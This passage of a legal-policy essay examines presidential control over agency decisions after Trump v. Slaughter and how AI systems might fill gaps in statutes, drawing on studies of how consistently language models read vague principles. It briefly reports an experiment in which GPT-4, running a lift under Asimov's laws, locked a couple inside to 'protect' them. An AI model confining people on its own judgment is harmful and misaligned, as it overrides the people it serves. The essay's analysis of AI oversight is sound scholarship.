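Stack, in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws*, argues that this difference in wording matters because a statute lets the President direct a decision only if it names the President. Congress has long given some powers to officials on the express condition that the President controls how they use them. Those conditions would be unnecessary, he reasons, if every grant to an official already included presidential control. Strauss, in *Overseer, or “The Decider”?*, accepts that the Constitution puts one President at the head of the government,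 but sees the President's job as overseeing the agencies' work, not doing it for them.

A friend-of-the-court brief from the Manhattan Institute takes the opposite view. It describes a chain of command from the President to agency heads to the officers below them, and argues that the power to direct these people is at least as important as the power to remove them. *The DIY Unitary Executive* (2021) falls in between. It argues that a President who takes over an agency's choice must follow every procedure Congress attached to it and "do the decider's work", and predicts that most Presidents will find this isn't worth the trouble.

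In the air-pollution example, the system would use 8 under Stack's argument and 10 under the Manhattan Institute's. Under the intermediate view, it would use 10 only if the President had reviewed the evidence and the public comments in the way the Administrator was required to.

### The 2025 order on legal interpretation

President Trump's February 2025 order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), settles part of this question, at least for executive branch employees. It makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". An employee may not advance a different reading as the position of the United States in a regulation, in guidance or in court unless the President allows it or the Attorney General does so in writing.

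This complicates the search for a statute's best reading. Since *Loper Bright*, an executor has had to predict which reading a court would adopt. But if the Attorney General has issued an opinion, officials must now use its reading, even if they expect a court to reject it. The order doesn't bind judges, so the agency could spend years on a rule that its own lawyers thought unlawful. Once a court has ruled, the executor has good reason to follow the court, because the order requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

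The order takes its definition of "employees" from a civil-service statute about people who hold government jobs, so, read literally, it doesn't cover software. This makes little practical difference, because the order does cover the employees who install the software and write its instructions.

The order is less decisive on policy. Trump declared that its aim was presidential control of the whole executive branch. He told independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review, required their chairs to consult regularly with his advisers, and let the budget director adjust their spending to advance his priorities. He exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. But the order states that it doesn't impair authority that a law gives to an agency or its head. An opinion about what "requisite" means would therefore bind EPA's staff, but the choice between 8 and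 10 would formally remain the Administrator's.

### The power to dismiss

A President who can't make an official's decision may still be able to dismiss the official. Presidents have always been able to dismiss EPA's Administrator, but Congress had limited their power to dismiss the members of many commissions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

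The FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute let a President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same provision.

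The Court ruled against her by 6 votes to 3 and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President alone, that officials who use it act on his behalf, and that he can answer for them only if he is free to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and files lawsuits under some 80 statutes, and the majority considered all of this executive work. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" practices and left the FTC to work out what they are, and Roberts called the power to fill that gap "executive through and through".

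Writing for the Court, Roberts left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal, and he accepted that some offices carry no executive power. He also set apart the Federal Reserve, because early national banks that influenced monetary policy had operated without full presidential control. Justice Thomas did not join this passage. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by a vote that Ballotpedia gives as 5–4, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let one governor argue her case before firing her.

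The position of lower-ranking officials is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address officers appointed by agency heads, and that its reasoning may also affect civil servants. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them.

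*Slaughter* is a decision about dismissal. Roberts wrote that the Chief Executive must control the FTC, which supports the argument that the President can direct officials' decisions. But the majority didn't rule on whether the President can make a commissioner's decision for her, or whether her refusal has any legal effect before she is fired. Even without that power, the President can keep dismissing human officials until one agrees, but dismissal is public and takes time, and the Senate must approve a permanent successor.

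An AI system holds no office from which it could be removed, and whoever controls it can change its instructions without a nomination or a vote. Whenever two of its superiors disagree, it faces the question that *Slaughter* left open. If it had to enter either 8 or 10 this afternoon, it could not tell from *Slaughter* which number to use.

### Powers that Congress gave to somebody else

The President can now influence choices that Congress gave to a bipartisan commission. As Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent, requiring members from both parties no longer guarantees much, because a President can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the decision, the FTC had only two members left.

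Roberts defended this result on grounds of accountability, arguing that voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when one elected person is responsible for everything the executive does. He also doubted that commissions had ever been free of politics. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, argued that shielding an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Roberts also saw no limit to Slaughter's argument. If Congress could protect the FTC's commissioners because protection seemed reasonable, it could do the same at EPA and in most of the Justice Department.

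Sotomayor answered that the Constitution values stability and impartial administration as well as accountability to the President. Presidents could already influence the FTC in other ways, by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities clearly shifted from one administration to the next. Her strongest evidence is about what Congress thought it was doing. A historian of the commissions found that nobody had proposed creating the FTC without making it independent. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House added the same protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board.

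Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shares much of this worry. He describes a business that has fallen out of favour with the White House. It might survive an FCC investigation, then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices, an in-house case at the workplace safety agency, and finally a prosecution for a new offence that the securities regulator had defined. When he asks whether Congress would have delegated so much without the promise of independence, he answers "maybe", but "very possibly not".

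The argument about Congress's expectations is persuasive for the FTC and the labour board, but it can't explain most of the open-ended wording in federal law. Congress also gave very broad powers to EPA and the Departments of Energy and Labor, whose heads the President could always dismiss. The argument from accountability works best for choices people notice, and very few voters will ever hear which discount rate the Energy Department used for refrigerators. But voters had no better way to punish an independent commissioner for a choice like that.

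In 1935 the Court described the FTC as "charged with the enforcement of no policy except the policy of the law". That nearly describes a compliant AI executor. The description did not fit the commissioner in that case, William Humphrey, a former congressman with close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. President Roosevelt fired him for obstructing the New Deal. Gorsuch argues more generally that making policy almost always means trading off competing values, even when technical experts do it. A more skilled or more obedient expert would still have to make those trade-offs.

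### What each side would do about it

The majority sees the next election as the main safeguard against bad presidential choices. Gorsuch wants the courts to do more, because a President would probably veto any bill that took back Congress's powers. He would have judges enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, strike down vague offences, and send more disputes to independent judges and juries. His approach would reduce the power that Congress can hand over, no matter who uses it.

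Froomkin (2024), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, proposed a narrower use of the doctrine, in which courts would restrict broad grants of authority to the President, which threaten Congress's supremacy, but not broad grants to agencies. *Slaughter* makes that distinction harder to maintain, since a grant to a commission is now much closer to a grant to the President.

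Congress could still change how commissions work. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. These rules could slow an agency down or stop it altogether, but their effect would depend on careful drafting. If the law required four votes on a five-seat commission, the President couldn't get around it by firing the two minority members, because the remaining three could not act. If it required four-fifths of the members in office, those three could act on their own.

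Shah (2022) would accept presidential direction but try to tie it to the statute's aims rather than the President's own agenda. This would help a compliant AI executor, which could refuse an order unrelated to the law it was carrying out. It would help less in the air-pollution example, where the President and the Administrator can both claim to be protecting public health and disagree only about how strong the evidence has to be.

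### An opinion on everything

In all of these disputes the President has told somebody what he wants, but for most decisions he never will. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious Presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues, and have left the rest to officials. He thinks AI could change that. The White House could train a model on a President's speeches, orders, policy statements and social media posts, and use it to predict the President's views on anything else. The model might infer his view of a rule on wetlands permits from his energy policy, and his view of guidance on organic food labels from his priorities for farming.

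Staff would then check the model by showing the President a sample of its decisions and correcting it where he disagreed. In a conversation with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein described officials having to clear their decisions with this "oracle" before acting. He meant this as a warning, because he thinks the Supreme Court's theory of a single, all-controlling executive was never practical with millions of employees and becomes dangerous once technology makes it workable.

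Sampling would catch some errors but miss many. Suppose the model misjudges the President's view in one decision out of twenty, and staff show him twenty decisions a month. The chance that the sample contains no mistakes is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. If the model made 100,000 decisions that month, about 5,000 would be wrong, and correcting one would not identify the others.

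Goldsmith doubts that a President's preferences are stable enough to learn. He cited a September 2025 military strike in which American forces attacked a boat a second time. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein, going by what he knew of Trump, guessed that Trump would have ordered it, as long as it brought no bad publicity. A model trained on the same public record could easily have produced the same guess. Goldsmith also worries about losing the deliberation in which officials raise facts the President didn't know.

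Rozenshtein replied that the model doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the officials who guess at the President's wishes today. He expects its advantage to be greatest in obscure decisions that no political appointee has time to watch. That is plausible, but even a very accurate prediction of what someone would order is not an order.

### Is a predicted preference an instruction?

The best argument for treating it as one is that good subordinates in any ordinary office anticipate what their superiors want, and nobody thinks they are usurping power. Roberts also wrote, about some early government boards, that a President who keeps people in office is responsible for what they do. By the same reasoning, a President who keeps a model in use is responsible for its results.

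But the President can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A subordinate who guesses what the President wants has made the decision, and can explain it or be fired for it. If a model predicts what the President wants instead, the official who used it can say that the President wanted the result, and the President can truthfully say that he had never heard of the matter. That would make it even harder for voters to know whom to blame, though the majority put the President in charge mainly so that they could.

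A President could try to solve this with a general order to follow the model. That would be a real instruction, but it would leave any particular question as open as an order to "strike a sensible balance" would. The answer would come from the model, and would depend on which speeches its designers included and how heavily they weighted recent ones.

Predicting what the President would want also differs legally from following an actual instruction. The 2025 order gives force to the President's and Attorney General's opinions, not to forecasts of them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has also excused agencies from answering public comments that attack a policy choice the President lawfully ordered, but an agency could hardly claim that excuse if the President had made no choice. It would have to defend the rule under arbitrary-or-capricious review, and the President's probable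 preference is not among the seven factors that Congress listed for appliance standards. If *The DIY Unitary Executive* is right that a President must do the decider's work, a prediction does not meet that requirement at all, because the President has done none of the work.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the more important system to work in the other direction, collecting information from across the government to advise the President personally. The President would still decide, but DiNapoli asks what happens if a President starts to defer to the advice, and whether the Constitution requires independent judgment. The Justice Department's legal advisers have long maintained that the President can't delegate certain acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. They had delegation to other people in mind, but it would be odd if the rule were looser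 for a machine.

### Software in the official's place

Goldsmith suggested that a sensible President might prefer several models, each trained on a trusted cabinet secretary or a lower-ranking expert. This would fit the statutes better, since they usually name the secretary. It would still leave open whether software can make a choice that Congress gave to a person.

The usual wording of delegation statutes gives little support for delegating work to AI. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2025 that Congress routinely lets agency heads delegate to subordinate "officers or employees". Software is neither, and Congress wrote most of these laws long before anyone could have meant to include it. DiNapoli asks whether AI agents that replaced members of the Cabinet would count as "Officers of the United States". If so, the Constitution would require them to be appointed, with the Senate's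 consent for the most senior posts. If not, they would be using an officer's power without holding the office.

The safer reading is that an official may take advice from software but has to make the decision. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement when it let a private company prepare figures for the FCC, as long as the FCC made the final decision.

Whether an official has made a decision depends on how much the official settled in advance. Nobody needs to approve each result of the formula for power adapters, because Congress left nothing to choose. If the Energy Secretary picks a discount rate of 3 percent and a system applies it to every appliance, the Secretary has made that choice. Asylum is harder. Rozenshtein thinks it would be fairly simple to build a model that scores every application, and that an administration could tune it to be as strict or as generous as it liked.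 Whoever sets the threshold is making asylum policy, so if an engineer sets it, the official Congress named has not made that decision.

Under the Sixth Circuit's test, an agency gets discretion when Congress has written something like "if the Administrator finds". If an AI system made the finding and the Administrator never looked at it, a challenger could raise that in court, and a judge might reasonably ask why the court should defer to a judgment the Administrator didn't make.

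Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require a human to take part in critical decisions, but he fears this would become a rubber stamp. His fear is reasonable, because an official who signed 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than half a minute for each.

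## Do AI systems read vague instructions consistently?

An official who relies on software for a finding or a draft also relies on how the software reads the law. If it read the same vague phrase differently on different days, the agency would be treating identical cases differently. If its reading never varied, people might conclude that the phrase had a definite meaning after all. Researchers have tested how consistently language models apply vague wording, and federal agencies have begun to use them in work where consistency matters.

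### What agencies use AI for

OMB's 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, excluding those at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105 percent because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it listed research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known were still being developed or trialed.

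Many of these systems do office work that has little to do with interpreting law, but others come closer. The Social Security Administration has about 33 uses for AI, and about half of them help provide services and process benefits. At the health department, two tools look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the President's orders against diversity programmes. The President wrote those orders, so the tools don't have to predict his preferences, but they still have to determine what the orders cover.

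Agencies have also begun to use AI to draft regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough," and thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. At a staff demonstration, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One attendee recalled that the sample proposal seemed to lack the regulation's actual text.

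Other tools look for rules to repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) built SweetREX to find parts of regulations that no statute requires, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* quotes a claim that a DOGE tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department in under two weeks.

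Whether a statute requires a rule is a question of interpretation, and even a statute that does require one may not specify what the rule must say. Congress ordered EPA to set air-quality limits without giving the numbers, so a tool that looked for anything no statute required could flag the number in nearly every such rule.

### Help with a decision, or the decision itself

OMB requires extra safeguards, such as testing before deployment, for "high-impact" AI. The definition, as quoted in the National Law Review, covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies put 445 uses in this category. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

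Whether an AI use is classed as high-impact depends heavily on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as risky in 2024 and no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, took a similar view in an August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It considers AI output generally outside the definition if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result.

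That test makes sense if the official could reach a different result. But suppose a benefits officer reads an AI system's summary of a claim, and the summary leaves out the only doctor's letter that supports the claim. The officer still makes the decision, but the summary has largely determined it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it played any part.

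Some officials doubt that agencies can keep checking AI systems' work. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the Agriculture Department, said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI tools do the work and report back, giving them minimal privileges and monitoring them constantly. Speaking at the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people involved. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency should use no more AI output than its staff have time to review. Some output is also harder to review. A lawyer can check whether a draft rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again.

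Outsiders can't do the checking either, because agencies don't disclose which rules they wrote with AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling makes this point in an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), where she calls policy decisions "human terrain". On the Notice & Comment blog, she also argues that AI systems are not capable of making policy decisions that depend on values. They may not make such decisions well, but if an official asks a model for a pollution limit, it will usually supply a number, which takes effect if the official signs the rule.

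### Five models and 56 principles

AI training provides the most direct test of how models handle vague rules. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by the company Anthropic, a model judges responses against written principles, and those judgments shape how another model behaves. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that such principles can be as vague as a statute and that there is no equivalent of an appeals court to correct the judgments.

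They give an example in which GPT-4 ran a lift under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When told of a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. When told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same law, because keeping them there might do more harm.

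For the main experiments, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from those Anthropic had published for its model Claude. One requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". They took real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked five models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 2-27B and Gemma 3-27B) whether the chatbot's responses complied. In a first round of 1,000 conversations, the models disagreed more than half the time on 20 of the principles. On two of those, about universal equality and about desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations.

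To measure how badly the panel was divided, the researchers used entropy. If a share p of the interpreters answer yes and the rest answer no, then

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. A panel that agrees on one conversation and splits four to one on the next has an average entropy of 0.36.

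Judges also disagree about vague texts, and they try to limit the disagreement by following recognised methods of interpretation. A textualist keeps close to the words, while a purposivist asks what the law was meant to achieve. Judges also use many smaller rules of thumb, called canons. He et al. wrote 12 instructions modelled on these methods and gave them to the panel one at a time. The test used 5,000 conversations and the five principles that had caused the most disagreement.

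The panel disagreed most, or nearly most, when it had no instruction about method. How much a method helped depended on the principle. Many of the 12 methods reduced disagreement about the principle on avoiding assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the principle on humanity's benefit.

An agency could copy this by telling its systems to read every statute narrowly. Its results would probably become more uniform, but the instruction would also determine the outcome of every case where narrow and broad readings conflict. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, although most read a few principles narrowly. An agency that gave no instruction would therefore still get a method of interpretation, but it might not know which one.

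### Rewriting the rule until everyone agrees

The other way to reduce disagreement is to change the text. He and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, play 12 interpreters, each following one of the methods, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model produced ten candidates at a time and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original words.

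They worked on five principles, and these are the results for four of them over 5,000 conversations:

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
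| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates those freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |

With 12 interpreters, the average would be 0.413 if exactly one dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about 8 conversations out of 100. For the revisions in the table, most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

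Some of the new agreement probably arose because the edits made the rules easier to obey. The last two revisions in the table replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite, and most everyday conversations satisfy the ban automatically. For example, interpreters can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's soup recipe "respects" privacy, since it has nothing to do with privacy, but it plainly doesn't infringe anyone's. The fifth principle raised the same issue, because a duty to oppose torture demands more than a duty not to promote it. He and colleagues accept that their method makes judgments more consistent without guaranteeing that they match what the rule's author intended.

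They compare this rewriting to an agency turning a vague statute into precise regulations, or to Congress amending a law. The comparison is a good one. If the Energy Department defines a "significant" saving as 10 percent, all its staff will apply the same threshold, because the department chose a number that Congress had left out. An AI executor that privately reworded a statute until all its copies agreed would be making the same sort of choice, but without publishing a proposal or hearing objections.

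### Do models agree with ordinary readers?

Judges often ask how an ordinary person would understand a word, and some have begun to put the question to language models. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, did so in a case about whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that because the models learn from writing as varied as novels and online comment threads, they can help predict how people normally use words.

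*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, about 30 per dispute. The researchers put the same disputes to 15 models: eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two each of OLMo 2 and Gemma, one Ministral, GPT-2 and GPT-4. They asked each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

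The models' verdicts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. When the researchers asked Llama 70B whether it agreed that the customer was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that the customer was covered, the share of verdicts for the customer changed by 44 percentage points.

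That test is rather harsh, since some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under every wording in only five of the 138 disputes, but in 125 it gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings. It also came closest to the human readers. After the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its probabilities, GPT-4 matched the majority 83 percent of the time. Always finding for the customer would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time.

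Some of GPT-4's mistakes were odd. In one dispute, a home insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined the walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the artist.

Purushothama and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar results. Choi produced 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that models' answers varied considerably with the phrasing. Waldon and colleagues showed that someone could easily steer a model by subtly editing the question. This creates a risk of "prompt shopping", in which a person rephrases a question until the model gives the answer they want. Supporters of using models for legal questions reply that models don't have to be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives.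 That is a fair standard, but a person can rephrase a question in seconds and never show anyone the failed attempts. Ascher sensibly recommends that anyone who reviews a model's output should also see the prompts.

All of these results come from models that are now old. He's panel included some models that were recent in 2025, while Purushothama and colleagues mostly left out models with extensive later training because they wanted to test the claim that reading a vast amount of text is enough. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable and probably steadier when somebody rephrases a question, so the error rates above shouldn't be applied to them. Ascher informally observed that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments when it was told to be candid. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the model does when several arguments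 are reasonable.

### Consistent and correct

Three of the 15 models in the insurance experiment gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Two always found for the customer, which matched the human majority in 61 percent of disputes, and one always found against the customer, which matched it in 39 percent. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. A test that measured only the consistency of their verdicts would have given them a perfect score.

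A capable model would be consistent for better reasons. Ascher notes that chance affects a model's answers, recommends asking more than once, and treats agreement as grounds for greater confidence. Repeating a question can catch random errors, but it works much less well for mistakes that every copy of the model shares.

Suppose a legal question has a correct yes-or-no answer and each reader has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If ten independent readers all agree, the chance that they are wrong is about one in a million. If the readers are ten copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the chance is still one in five. Models from different companies would be a better check, though they are trained on much of the same text and may share some errors.

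Where the statute leaves the question open, no answer is correct, even if every copy of a model gives the same one. Suppose Congress lets an agency waive a fee for "undue hardship". Half of the agency's officials waive the fee if it exceeds 5 percent of a family's monthly income, and the other half only if it exceeds 10 percent. A family whose fee is 7 percent of its income has an even chance of a waiver, depending on which official handles its case. If the agency replaces all the officials with copies of one model that happens to use the 10 percent threshold, every such family pays. The entropy of these decisions falls from 1 to 0, even though the statute doesn't specify a threshold.

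The new arrangement has important advantages. A family's bill no longer depends on which official it gets, and the family can predict what the system will do. But nobody in the government chose the 10 percent line, which is now national policy. It came from the model's training, or perhaps from a phrase in its instructions.

The old arrangement also made disagreement between officials visible. Lawyers noticed when one office granted what another refused, and the agency came under pressure to explain itself. If every office refuses, the refusals look as though the law required them. If the supplier later released a version of the model that drew the line at 6 percent, thousands of families would stop paying without anyone announcing a change of policy.

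Disagreement between models is a reason to reread a statute, but it doesn't prove that the statute leaves the question open. One model may have misread a negative, as several did in the insurance experiment. Courts have had to look for a single best reading since 2024, and they may find one even in a text that divides careful readers. Agreement among copies of the same model mostly reflects the model rather than the statute.

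## What could a compliant AI do where the statute gives no answer?

An AI system that has to recommend whether the Department of Energy (DOE) should adopt the $500 appliance standard gets two lawful answers, because the standard passes at a discount rate of 3 percent and fails at 7. A compliant AI executor has no policy aims that would make it prefer one rate. It could refer the question to an official, infer what the Congress that passed the law would have wanted, follow the President's wishes, apply a fixed procedure, or use whichever rate its training inclines it towards. Each method puts the decision in different hands:

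| Basis for the choice | Result for the appliance | Whose judgment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refer it to the Energy Secretary | Whichever rate the Secretary picks | The Secretary's, if the system presents the options fairly |
| Infer what the enacting Congress wanted | Probably 3 percent | The system's, or that of whoever chose its method of inference |
| Follow the President's wishes | Both rates from a written order, probably 7 percent from a prediction | The President's in an order, the model builders' in a prediction |
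| Apply a fixed procedure | Depends on how it handles conflicting rates | That of the officials who wrote the procedure |
| Rely on trained dispositions | Whatever rate the model tends to use | The developer's, perhaps unintentionally |

### Referring the question

Congress told the Secretary to decide whether a standard is economically justified, so asking the Secretary is the most clearly lawful option. The system would need the Secretary's reasons for a discount rate as well as the rate itself, or it would have to draft reasons that the Secretary really accepted. In 1985 a federal appeals court told DOE to reconsider its analysis of appliance standards, partly because DOE had failed to reasonably justify a 10 percent discount rate, according to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter (1985). At that rate the savings in the example would be worth only $342.

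The system might also find far more open questions than DOE's leaders could answer. If it found 6,000 a year and the Secretary spent half an hour on each, answering them would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The Secretary could delegate them to subordinates, but the agency would then need more staff to answer them, which would defeat the purpose if it had adopted AI to save staff time.

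The system could refer only the questions that change the result. The weakest of the three standards passes at both rates, so the system wouldn't need to ask which rate to use for it. But this approach can miss choices that matter only in combination. At 3 percent, the strong standard passes by $37. Two minor assumptions, about installation and repairs, might each add $20 to the owner's costs. Neither would change the result alone, so the system would refer neither, but together they would turn the $37 gain into a $3 loss.

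The Secretary could also settle many cases with one answer, such as a single rate for all appliances. That would save a lot of time, but somebody would have to decide which cases are alike. It is doubtful that a rate chosen for refrigerators also suits furnaces, because a landlord may buy the furnace while the tenant pays the heating bill. If the AI system sorts the questions, it decides which cases are alike before any official sees them.

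A busy official may also answer differently depending on whether they read that a 3 percent discount rate "saves more energy" or that a 7 percent rate "protects buyers from higher prices". Referral works best when the official sees both descriptions, knows which standards each rate would block, and has time to ask for other options. That is realistic for a discount rate that applies to a whole programme, but not for thousands of small assumptions.

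### Reconstructing what Congress wanted

The system could instead try to work out what the legislators who passed the appliance law would have chosen. This works well for some questions. In the 1985 case, for example, the court inferred from the act and its legislative history that Congress wanted DOE to use reasonably current data.

The evidence about discounting is weaker. The law's energy-saving aim favours the lower discount rate, but a legislator worried about the higher price of appliances could reasonably have preferred 7 percent.

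Even perfect knowledge of what every legislator wanted might not produce an answer. Suppose the Senate passed the law 55 to 45. Among the supporters, 30 wanted a rate of 3 percent and 25 wanted 7 percent, while all 45 opponents preferred 7. Then 3 percent wins 30 to 25 among the senators who voted for the law, but 7 percent wins 70 to 30 in the whole Senate. The bill may have passed only because it contained no rate, since writing in 3 percent could have lost it 25 votes. In that case, an executor that applied 3 percent on Congress's behalf would be enforcing a law that Congress would have rejected.

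Careful interpretation may close some apparent gaps. But if a court would find that Congress left the rate to DOE, a guess about what legislators privately wanted has no legal force. A wrong guess is also hard to correct, because the Congress that passed the statute can no longer be asked, and the current one would have to pass a new law.

### Following the President

President Trump brought back the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in his order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). But that version uses discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, so even a presidential order on discounting didn't settle whether the appliance standard passes.

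A model trained to predict the President's wishes would probably choose 7 percent. The same order contains a "ten-for-one rule" for cutting regulations, and a rate that blocks a new standard fits that aim. The model might also copy the 7 percent rate that the White House uses as a bookkeeping convention in its regulatory accounts. But OIRA explains that the rate in those accounts doesn't favour costs or savings, because either may come first. With an appliance, the buyer always pays first and saves later, so a higher rate always weakens the case for the standard.

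Predicting the President's preferences would solve the workload problem, since a model could answer all 6,000 questions in a day, but a predicted preference is not an order. Errors would also be hard to notice, because the President's silence could mean that he agrees with a decision or that he has never heard of it.

### Applying a fixed procedure

DOE could decide in advance what to do when a standard passes at one rate and fails at the other. It might approve any standard that passes at either rate, which would allow this one, or only those that pass at both, which would block it. This standard would fail by about $26 if DOE averaged the two results, and by $33 if it used the midpoint rate of 5 percent. A computer can apply any of these rules to thousands of cases, and DOE could publish the rule and defend it in court. But an official choosing among the rules can easily work out which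 standards each would block.

Public comment doesn't remove the choice either. In 2011, when DOE was planning a review of its rules, some commenters wanted it to discount savings at consumer credit rates. At a credit-card rate of 20 percent, the savings in the example would be worth only $210. The environmental group NRDC called using consumer credit rates inappropriate and argued for a rate of no more than 5 percent. That limit still allows either result, since the standard fails at 5 percent and just passes at 4. An agency has to consider such arguments, but it doesn't count them as votes, so somebody must still judge which are better.

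Experts may disagree with the officials who consult them. EDGI describes the 2023 version of Circular A-4 as the product of leading research and extensive public input. But one of the nine peer reviewers reports, in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, that most of the nine thought basic parts of the changes to discounting and to the analysis of who gains and loses were ill-advised. Both accounts can be true, because the White House consulted widely and then made its own decision.

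According to Xie, the 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and the White House rescinded it in February 2025. An executor that followed the official procedure exactly would have changed its method twice within a year, although Congress hadn't amended the appliance law.

Changing the discount rate wouldn't settle every question that cost-benefit analysis leaves open. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the 2023 changes, expects the choice between measuring economic efficiency and measuring social welfare more broadly to remain central to the method. That choice includes whether to give extra weight to poorer households' losses.

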